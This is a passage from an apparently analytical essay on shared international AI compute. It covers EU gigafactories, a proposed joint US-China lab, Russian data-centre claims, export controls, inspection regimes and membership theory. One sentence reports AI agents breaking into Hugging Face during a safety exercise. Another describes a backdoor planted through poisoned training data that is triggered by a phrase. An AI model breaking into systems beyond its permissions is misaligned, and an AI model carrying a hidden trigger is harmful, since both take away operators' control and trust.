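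In 2024, the Centre estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That €25 billion would not be enough today to build one data centre like the one at New Carlisle.

### What the EU has funded instead

The EU has adopted a programme of "AI gigafactories", large data centres that private consortia will own and governments will help pay for, rather than setting up this institution. The legal change took effect on 20 January 2026 (Bonini, 2026, *EU Council paves way for the creation of artificial intelligence gigafactory*). Ten member states attached a statement to it that supported the plan but listed concerns to settle before bidding began (Council of the EU, 2026). Two of the ten, Austria and the Netherlands, are not among the eighteen that later signed up to buy computing time.

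EuroHPC opened bidding for AI gigafactories on 30 July. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the programme will support up to seven projects with up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from national governments. The Commission hopes investors will add another €20 billion. Four medium-sized projects could each receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Three large projects could each receive twice as much.

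Only the first phase has firm funding, which totals €1 billion from the EU. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments haven't agreed, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The EU and the host country each pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. At that rate, €1 billion from the EU supports about €5.9 billion of equipment in total. That is roughly what Epoch AI thinks the Horinger site in China cost, but the EU would spread it over as many as seven sites.

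Some potential bidders are hesitating. Industry experts quoted in the same Fakti.bg report, which relays another outlet, said few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and use, because they think demand is closer to 30% training and 70% use.

### How countries share a machine today

EuroHPC already runs shared computers on a smaller scale. According to LB.ua's *Канада приєднається до мережі суперкомп’ютерів Євросоюзу* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico's, its network has 14 supercomputers and 38 participating countries. These include all 27 EU members, plus Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Israel and Türkiye.

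LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is the clearest example of joint ownership. EuroHPC and a consortium of European countries each paid half of its budget of about €202 million. Norway, Iceland and Switzerland belong to the consortium although they are outside the EU. EuroHPC distributes half of the computing time to researchers across its member countries, and the consortium divides the other half in proportion to what each country paid.

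Finland contributed about €50 million, or a quarter of LUMI's total budget, so it gets about a quarter of the machine's computing time. That is like having LUMI to itself for a little over a week each month. A country that paid €10 million would get 5%, or 36 hours a month. Researchers in either country can also apply for time from EuroHPC's half.

The founding regulation of 2018 gave the EU half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and the participating states the other half. For decisions on buying and running machines of LUMI's class, each state's votes depended on its contribution, and a proposal needed 75% of the total. The EU could therefore block any proposal, but to pass one it needed the support of states that held half of the national votes. These rules protected the participating states much more than Forethought's draft treaty would, because under that treaty one country can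 win ordinary votes alone.

The gigafactories are less of a joint venture, because a private consortium will own each one and governments will receive part of its computing time for five years. In guidance written before the bidding opened, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking said the EU and the states would receive a percentage of capacity but didn't specify what percentage. The table is based on three assumptions: computing time is divided in proportion to funding, a large project receives the maximum €1 billion from the EU, and it has 100,000 chips, the minimum size Abecassis and colleagues expected.

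| Payer | Contribution to equipment | Share | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €1.0 billion | 17% | 17,000 |
| Host country | €1.0 billion | 17% | 17,000 |
| Private owners | €3.9 billion | 66% | 66,000 |

If the EU's 17,000 chips were H100s running at the speed assumed earlier for Colossus 2, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about five weeks. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan, would take more than four and a half years, almost the whole contract. Even with newer chips, which are several times faster, the EU would have to combine its shares of several sites to train a frontier model. Under the current scheme, it will divide the computing time among companies, researchers and public bodies.

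Countries that sign the joint purchase but don't host a site may buy computing time at a site in another country. If a site spans borders, each host pays for the part on its own territory. The Nordic and Baltic plan mentioned earlier is a bid for a cross-border site, and its members include a British company, Nscale (TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*).

Nscale can take part because eligibility depends on where a company is established. Companies can come from EuroHPC's participating states, from specified countries associated with EU research programmes, and from others that don't threaten the EU's security interests. A country can also sign a cooperation agreement on gigafactories, which in principle lifts the restrictions on its companies. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a majority-ownership rule for consortia and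 a ban on "high-risk vendors" in the supply chain. The regulation's wording is about security, autonomy and strategic interests, which a government can assess without deciding whether another country's values match its own. The news service Agence Europe nevertheless describes the eligible countries as EU members and those "sharing the same values".

### Switzerland at the edge

Switzerland is one country that depends on these rules. It hosts much of the original CERN, has two leading technical universities and had the world's seventh most powerful supercomputer in early 2025. Yet when von der Leyen announced the gigafactories as a way to replicate CERN's success, a Commission spokeswoman told reporters that "normally this initiative is aimed at EU countries" and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic (Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*).

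The obstacle was political. Talks on a general agreement between Switzerland and the EU had collapsed in 2021, and Swiss universities had only just regained access to European research programmes. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that if the new negotiations failed, Switzerland would be back where it started. He also feared that the EU would call AI strategic and shut out non-members, as it had in cyber security.

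Neither happened. On 10 November 2025, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that made Switzerland an associate of the EU's main research and digital programmes from the start of that year (*Status update*, 2025, from SERI, the Swiss research ministry). A month later, SERI announced that the Commission had also opened the strategic calls for 2026 and 2027, including those on AI, to Swiss applicants.

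Switzerland has now joined the network but remains outside much of the gigafactory programme. The sites will be in the EU, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Any participating state may in principle join in buying computing time, but all eighteen signatories are EU members. The programmes Switzerland has joined end in 2027, before most gigafactories could open, so it will probably need to agree new terms.

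Von der Leyen announced in October 2026 that Canada is joining EuroHPC. Joining gives Canadian companies and researchers access to European supercomputers, but it doesn't give Canada the founder's vote that the Centre for Future Generations proposed.

### American chips

It is unclear whether such a coalition would be independent of the United States. The headline of TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) said that the alliance "doesn't depend on Washington". According to LB.ua, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was more cautious, calling shared computing one of the most obvious short-term options for middle-sized AI powers but saying that for now it doesn't reduce their actual dependence on the United States.

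He is right about the hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to supply the gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their plan assumes continued access to chips sold largely by American companies. They reply that the partnership should build good models first, which may later speed up work on chips, rather than try to remove every dependency at once.

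Owning American chips is safer than renting time on them. A government that bans exports can't easily take back machines already running in Finland, whereas a cloud provider can close an account the same day. But the Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a ban would start to cause problems within about that time. American chip companies' own dependence on foreign suppliers is probably better protection. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to retaliate, while a purely European one would rely mostly on the Dutch, who haven't joined the gigafactory purchase.

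### Arriving late

Abecassis and colleagues expected the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026 and five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. Alice Recoque is now due in 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). Bidding for the gigafactories opened more than half a year late, with €10 billion of planned public money instead of €20 billion, according to the Czech newspaper e15 (*Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*).

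The deadline for bids was originally 12 November 2026. In early November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave 3 December for the large projects and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones, for which governments needed more time to finish their budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension for the large projects, to 30 December. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. If they sign in mid-2027, the first phase could open as late as the end of 2028. If the power of the world's largest site kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, it would by then be more than five times what it is today.

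Proponents answer that the coalition doesn't need to match this. In both proposals, they cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that came close to the frontier with far less money, and hope that new methods will matter more than size. Abecassis and colleagues add that hospitals, banks and governments want AI they can rely on, and that the investment would produce trained staff and useful infrastructure even if the partnership fell short.

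DeepSeek is a weak example for the memo to use, because if a single company can get close to the frontier cheaply, a country might do the same without a multinational partnership. The memo also rejects following closely behind the leaders as a strategy. Its point about reliability is more convincing, because reliability research doesn't require the biggest data centre. But that supports building a good laboratory of moderate size, which is closer to CERN for AI than to a bid for the frontier.

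### One more competitor

If the coalition did catch up, three blocs would be racing instead of two. Abecassis and colleagues hope the coalition would compete differently. It wouldn't have to satisfy shareholders, and it could attract researchers who worry about how companies build AI, which might push the companies to be more careful to keep those researchers. A coalition with its own frontier models would also have a stronger voice in negotiations over global rules.

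However, governments that believed the rest of the memo would find it hard to slow down. It calls for members to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it, lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits, and warns that time is running out. Unlike Forethought's plan, the memo has no limit on members' own training runs and no procedure for a pause. The Centre for Future Generations does better here, since its two safety frameworks would add approvals and security as models became more dangerous. But those rules would bind only the institution it proposes, so an American or Chinese developer could carry on while the Europeans waited.

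A coalition might therefore do more for safety by offering to stay below an agreed limit if the United States and China did too. The offer would matter only if both governments believed the coalition could otherwise build a frontier model, and its members currently have neither the chips nor the committed money.

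## Could rival powers share a data centre?

If no coalition of other countries could slow the race between the United States and China, the two governments would have to settle it themselves. Most of the plans so far would limit China's role. Forethought would admit it only as an ordinary member, and Belfield rejects a joint US-China project. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, instead propose merging a leading American AI laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Their example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, which they call "OpenSeek".

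### Would the winner be better off?

Goldstein and Salib begin with the belief, common in both capitals, that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world. They accept that this might be true, but it would also make losing terrible, since the loser could be annihilated in a war. The race might also start a war before anyone won, because a country that thought it was falling behind would have a motive to attack while it still could. Some commentators think the trailing side could disable its rival's AI without causing a full-scale war, but Goldstein and Salib note that this is strongly disputed.

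Suppose a government values parity with its rival at 0, winning at +100 and losing at −300. If there is no danger of war, it should prefer racing to parity only if its chance of winning is above 75%. If racing also carries a 10% chance that the trailing side attacks first, an outcome the government values at −500, its chance of winning if no attack occurs would have to be above about 89%.

So the argument is least persuasive to a government that feels sure of winning. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government could put its own chances above the threshold, although they can't both be right. The argument also assumes that the best AI gives a decisive military advantage. If it gave only an ordinary one, as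 a better fighter aircraft does, second place would be tolerable and neither side would give up much to avoid it.

### Sharing instead of disarming

Rivals have usually ended arms races by limiting arms, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear missile launchers in the New START treaty. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this would work for AI, and call AI disarmament "a nonstarter". They argue that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, while one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicines, discoveries and wealth that AI might have produced.

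But unlike a missile, an AI model can also be copied for almost nothing. If the leading country handed over its newest model, the other would catch up at once. A promise to do this wouldn't be credible, because a government could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. As long as it stayed the best, each government would know it had access to the most capable models and would have no reason to race.

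To keep the laboratory ahead, both governments would direct their AI investments to it and help it through regulation. It would offer researchers the highest pay and the most computing power. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that frontier AI may eventually need state investors anyway because it is so expensive, though American companies have so far been able to pay for sites such as New Carlisle. The proposal has no budget, voting rule or location. A location would be hard to find, because whichever government hosted the chips could seize them, and a neutral country would need the trust of both.

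The laboratory would also need a large share of the world's chips. Since the United States has 72% of global AI compute and China 10%, each would have to contribute more than 47% of its chips for the laboratory to have more compute than remained in the United States. Private companies own most of the American chips and would have to sell them, lend them or obey an order to hand them over. Merging OpenAI with DeepSeek wouldn't be enough if Google and Anthropic carried on as before.

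Goldstein and Salib's most ambitious condition is that the two countries split the compute for running trained models roughly equally, because a government with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of the same model. On today's figures for all AI compute, an equal split would give each country 41% of the world's total. The United States would have to give up 31 percentage points, three times China's current share, or stop expanding until China caught up. If the countries divided only the laboratory's own chips, American companies could still run the American version on all their other machines, and the imbalance would remain.

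### Secret projects and spies

The joint laboratory's lead is meant to remove the motive for a secret national project. But neither government can be sure that the laboratory is ahead, because a better one might exist without having been announced. A secret project could also start from the laboratory's own model, since each government would receive a version and could train it further on its remaining chips. Even a small improvement might give that government an edge.

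Goldstein and Salib could fairly reply that a laboratory with most of the best researchers and most of the chips would leave little for anyone else to work with, and that a secret project would have to hide both hundreds of thousands of processors and the absence of well-known scientists. This is plausible if the laboratory absorbs most of both countries' industries. If it absorbs only one company from each country, each government would need to inspect the other's data centres to rule out a secret project.

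Goldstein and Salib argue that some espionage would help a shared data centre, because the aim is for both countries to advance together. They compare it to employees of rival companies trading ideas at Silicon Valley parties, which the companies dislike. The argument works for training methods, which both members are supposed to know, but not for other secrets in the building, such as chip designs, passwords and details of software flaws that a capable model might find. The staff would be obvious recruitment targets for both countries' intelligence services. One service could also add training data that makes the model misbehave when given a particular phrase, and the other government might not notice until it relied on the model in a crisis.

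### One base model, two versions

The laboratory would train one base model and fine-tune it into an American version and a Chinese version, each adapted to its country's politics and values. This is a practical idea. The base model takes most of the computing, so the two countries would share the main expense. Fine-tuning largely determines what the model refuses to discuss, how it describes Taiwan, and whose instructions it follows, so each government could decide these for its own version. The two governments would still have to agree on the data for the base model and on what counts as too dangerous to train.

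The proposal doesn't exclude military use. It relies on both countries having powerful AI at the same time, so that neither can dominate the other. Goldstein and Salib want this to preserve the balance of power, much as nuclear deterrence does. This is less reassuring for Japan, India or Taiwan, because the two largest powers would have the best AI and everyone else would depend on them.

Sharing a base model would create a military problem. Inputs that fool one fine-tuned version may well fool the other, so each army could look for weaknesses in its rival's AI by experimenting on its own copy. A general who knew this would want a different model for weapons and command systems, trained somewhere the other side couldn't see. The joint laboratory would therefore give each side a motive to start a secret parallel project.

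Goldstein and Salib also expect the joint laboratory to ease the pressure to skimp on safety. But it must stay at the frontier or its members will start racing again, so it could slow down to take more care only if nobody else was about to overtake it. Both governments would therefore first have to restrain their own companies, and perhaps those of other countries.

### What Dmitriev claimed

Russia has proposed a looser arrangement. On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund and Vladimir Putin's investment envoy, told reporters he could see a joint Russian, Chinese and American data centre within two to three years. It could run on cheap Russian energy. He admitted the idea "may seem premature now", according to TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency.

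Dmitriev had been talking about such projects for months. According to the Russian site News.ru, he claimed in May that Chinese partners had "enormous" interest in building data centres in Russia. He said energy there could cost several times less than in many other countries and the northern climate would save on cooling. In October he said that Russia and the United States were negotiating over data centres, possibly powered by Russian nuclear plants. The business newspaper Kommersant reported his claim that the two sides had already drawn up a clear list of projects and would soon announce new initiatives. He also acknowledged "massive resistance" from various sides. In November he said he saw interest from Chinese colleagues and "even American colleagues", the newspaper Vedomosti reported.

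All these claims come from Dmitriev. Fakti.bg pointed out that he named no companies or sum of money, that nobody had announced a signed agreement, and that it was unclear whether American or Chinese officials had discussed the idea. He linked the proposal to a meeting between Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen the week before. But the meeting's only result was an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

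An American official has confirmed only that Washington is reviewing a request to lift sanctions on Dmitriev's fund, as part of an effort to improve relations with Russia and help end the war in Ukraine (TVN24's *Ukłon w stronę Kremla. "Symboliczny" fundusz*). The United States imposed those sanctions in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the European Union imposed its own in 2025. The American government had announced no decision by 30 October (Vivdych, 2026, *The US is reviewing a request to lift sanctions*). Until Washington lifts its sanctions, American companies can't lawfully go into business with the fund.

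### Chips that can't legally be shared

American export controls would affect both Dmitriev's data centre and OpenSeek. The controls already covered shipments of advanced chips to China and Russia, and on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to remote access. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

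The American rule on remote access to advanced computing covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows the site will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country under an American arms embargo (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked sites, so a project can't avoid it by dividing the work between buildings. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their use changes.

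The embargoed group includes both China and Russia, and the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take just over two years to complete a run the size of GPT-4's. Colossus 2 has almost two thousand times as much compute as the limit allows, and a joint laboratory would exceed the limit on its first day.

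A president who wanted such a project could have BIS license it, since it decides applications case by case. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). That matches Dmitriev's timetable. Older chips might be enough for a data centre that offers ordinary computing services, but Goldstein and Salib's plan would need newer ones because it fails unless the shared laboratory is the best in the world.

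Location is another difficulty for Dmitriev, whose main offer is Russian electricity. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ. The Russian government also isn't planning to depend on a shared site. The day before Dmitriev spoke, Putin said Russia would continue to develop sovereign AI, and Dmitriev himself said it must concentrate on its own competitive models.

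A Russian-Chinese centre seems more likely than one that also includes the United States, because Russia and China could use Chinese chips without US permission. In July 2026 the head of MTS Web Services, a Russian technology company, proposed a network of AI data centres in Siberia and the Russian Far East. China could supply the model design, hardware and training technology, while Russia supplied data and cultural context, according to TASS's *MTS Web Services proposes creating Russia-China AI alliance*. The company thought Russia could take "a leading role", which is hard to reconcile with that division of labour.

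### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed how to warn each other about AI but haven't agreed to build it together. They held their first government talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks didn't continue after the American government changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

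Trump and Xi made a new start in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other.

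The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for passing those reports to each other. This would test whether they can exchange embarrassing information, which a joint laboratory would require them to do every day.

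Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

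According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump announced on 20 November that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start. The day before, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

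The dispute over chips has made further progress harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo's reason was that Beijing could see a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom to talk to. McGuire thought the limited results of September might be close to the most that current relations would allow. A joint laboratory is a long way off, since it would require Washington to hand over the chips it is now restricting.

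### Inspecting each other's data centres instead

The two powers could also keep their own data centres and let inspectors check them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement of this kind in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members could still use today's models.

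Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but monitored. Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a site where inspectors could watch how it was used. That threshold is tiny compared with the largest sites, which have a million chips or more. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to go undeclared would therefore be too slow to do much harm, unless its owner could combine it with many others.

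Espionage would be less of a problem under an agreement to inspect national sites than in a joint laboratory. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a site held and roughly what they were used for, but they wouldn't need access to the weights or to work alongside the researchers. The two armies wouldn't end up with the same base model. Because the agreement would cover national sites, it would also deal with secret projects, which are the weak point of Goldstein and Salib's plan.

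MIRI's proposal doesn't fully solve the verification problems. Chips smuggled into China won't appear in the sales records that inspectors would compare with the declared total. To enforce a limit of 16 chips, inspectors would also have to find very small sites, which are harder to detect. MIRI would ban some AI research as well, so that new methods couldn't make small clusters dangerous. That ban is harder to verify than a chip count because research can be done on a whiteboard.

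Goldstein and Salib would object that MIRI's agreement is disarmament, with all the drawbacks they describe. The disagreement is about how dangerous the next models are. Losing some new medicines is acceptable to someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone otherwise, but not to someone who expects an ordinary technology with military uses. The two governments could also inspect each other's sites without such a low limit. They could set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, as in Forethought's plan, or set no limit and only report the largest runs.

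Another argument against a "CERN for AI" is that it would distract governments from creating an inspectorate. Ministers have limited time for AI diplomacy, and they would use it up on the new laboratory's sites, budgets and contracts. Governments could point to their joint project as proof of cooperation while their companies continued to train larger models at home. This argument is strong for the United States and China, because a joint laboratory can't reassure either side until somebody inspects the national sites. The inspectorate has to come first or at the same time, and once it exists the laboratory is less necessary.

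The best argument for a shared laboratory over inspections alone is that inspections offer governments nothing they want for its own sake. A laboratory offers models, computing time and jobs, which might persuade a reluctant government to accept inspection as part of a package. Inspections can also end quickly when relations deteriorate. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States lost its right to visit Russian missile bases. A government with thousands of its chips in a shared facility would have more to lose by walking out, although the host could also threaten to keep the chips.

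### Machines that rivals already share

Goldstein and Salib end with a story from the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would unite against an invasion by aliens. Gorbachev said they would. The summit also led to a plan to develop fusion energy together, which became ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

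The EU pays about 45% of ITER's construction costs and the other six members about 9% each. Members contribute mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to France, so companies in each country learn to build the machine, and all the members share the intellectual property. The project continued after the United States left in the late 1990s, and the United States rejoined in 2003. Russia still sent a magnet nine metres across from St Petersburg in November 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine.

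The ITER agreement restricts the project to peaceful uses, which is easy to accept because a reactor of this type has little military value. It confines hot gas with magnets, a line of research that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified in 1958. Fusion with powerful lasers is more sensitive because it produces conditions similar to those in a thermonuclear explosion. The United States does that work at Lawrence Livermore, one of its nuclear weapons laboratories, and doesn't share the facility with Russia or China. Governments could therefore share one type of fusion machine and keep the other at home. The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model can't be separated this way, because the same base model can help a chemist, a tax office and an air force.

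ITER is also very slow. In 2006 its members expected to start the machine in 2016, but their current schedule has research beginning in 2034, partly because the parts are made in so many countries. Members can tolerate such delays when nobody expects to sell fusion power soon. If each generation of chips lasts about four years, an AI laboratory delayed by 18 years would see four generations become obsolete before it opened, and its members would have given up on it long before then.

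SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, has brought together governments with even worse relations. When it opened in 2017, its members included Israel, Iran, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority. They share a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons produce intense X-rays for studying proteins, materials and archaeological finds. Researchers apply for time on it, which is awarded on scientific merit. A shared data centre could allocate some of its computing time in the same way.

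SESAME, a shared X-ray source for civilian research, gives its members no reason to fear one another. It began with parts from a second-hand German machine, and many countries have better ones. No member has to open its weapons programme or its own laboratories. Even so, sanctions made it difficult for Iran to pay its contributions, and in 2010 assassins killed two Iranian physicists connected with the project. If sanctions can obstruct payments for a modest X-ray source, they would certainly block a Russian share in an AI data centre.

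CERN shows how cooperation can end even when the work has little military value. Under its founding convention, CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Russia was never a full member, but its institutes helped to build the experiments and sent hundreds of scientists. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's member states decided not to renew the cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, but CERN continued to work with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow.

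Russia could not take the collider with it when it left CERN, and everything it had learned there was already public. But a country expelled from a shared AI laboratory could leave with a copy of the model's weights, unless hardware safeguards had kept them out of its reach. The remaining members would then have helped to arm a rival when relations were at their worst.

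## Should every country be able to join, and who decides?

All the plans described so far start from a list of members drawn up without asking the countries left off it. This seems hard to avoid, because a vote on the list would require first deciding who could vote, and a vote on that decision would raise the same question. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem.

### A group can't vote itself into existence

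In *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983), the American political theorist Frederick Whelan argued that democratic methods, whether majority vote or general consent, work only once there is a group to apply them to. He concluded that democratic theory can't determine which group that should be. Most countries got their borders from wars, treaties and inheritance, and held elections afterwards.

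Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected can depend on the result, and in those cases nobody can settle who should vote until the vote is over. Suppose the members of a shared facility vote on whether to release a translation model. Translators in Kenya may lose their work if the members vote yes, so they should have had a vote, but if the members vote no, the translators lose nothing and there was apparently no need to ask them.

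Goodin therefore includes everyone a decision might affect, whatever its outcome. Since the members also choose what to vote on, he extends this to everyone who might be affected by any possible proposal. He accepts that this means nearly everyone in the world.

Giving a vote to everyone who might be affected seems absurd for a town council, but less so for a facility that trains frontier models. Most of the facility's decisions are still minor, though, and countries outside the project don't need a vote on something like the cooling contract. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed giving people power in proportion to their stake in each decision. Under that rule, the owners would decide on the cooling contract, while other countries would also vote on whether to release a model.

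A narrower principle gives a say only to people a decision coerces. A baker who loses customers to a new supermarket is worse off, but nobody has coerced him. Arash Abizadeh, in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), counted both threats and the use of force as coercion. He argued that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore have a say in them. David Miller replied in 2010 that keeping people out of one place isn't coercion if they have reasonable alternatives. On Miller's view, refusing to sell a country chips might not be coercive, but threatening to cut off its trade unless it stops training large models would be.

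The two principles give different answers depending on what the facility does.

| What the facility does | States that Goodin's principle admits | States that the coercion principle admits |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to its model and sets no rules for outsiders | Nearly all | The members, including the host |
| Penalises any country that trains a large model | Nearly all | Every state the rule covers, even one with no chips |
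| Uses its model to attack another country's computers | Nearly all | The members and the target |

A club that only sells a product has a good case for limiting votes to its owners. That case is much weaker for Forethought's project, which would cut off AI trade with countries that trained AI above its limit. The more a project tries to control AI development elsewhere, the more outsiders can reasonably demand a say.

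Both principles are about people, but the members of a shared facility would be governments. If Belarus had a vote, its president would control it and might use it against the interests of Belarusians. Admitting every state is therefore an imperfect way to include everyone affected, even if no better one is available.

### Two organisations with different entry rules

Two existing AI organisations have handled membership very differently. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which promotes responsible AI, in 2020, citing "shared democratic values" in their opening statement. GPAI joined forces with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a new member must sign up to the OECD's AI principles, play an active part in advancing AI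 grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an opinion piece on the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, sets out its voting rules.

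| | GPAI | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 46 countries and the EU | 38 founding states, many of which have yet to ratify |
| Who can join | Countries that meet the conditions, if all existing members agree | Any state |
| Decisions | Consensus on new members | One vote each, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds |
| Dues | €20,000 a year | Annual dues, plus voluntary contributions |
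| Notable absentees | China, Russia, Indonesia | The United States, the rest of the G7, India, every EU country |

The 29 original signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering an invitation when Sytnik wrote. Seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates haven't.

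China ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later, its foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). A Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru (2026) gives the same date for the agreement itself, so it isn't clear whether the agreement is in force or only the decree.

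Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear on both GPAI's membership list and the list of WAICO's original signatories in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its list matches Reuters' regional totals. On recent population figures, each organisation covers roughly two fifths of the world's people, with India making up more than 40% of GPAI's share and China more than 40% of WAICO's.

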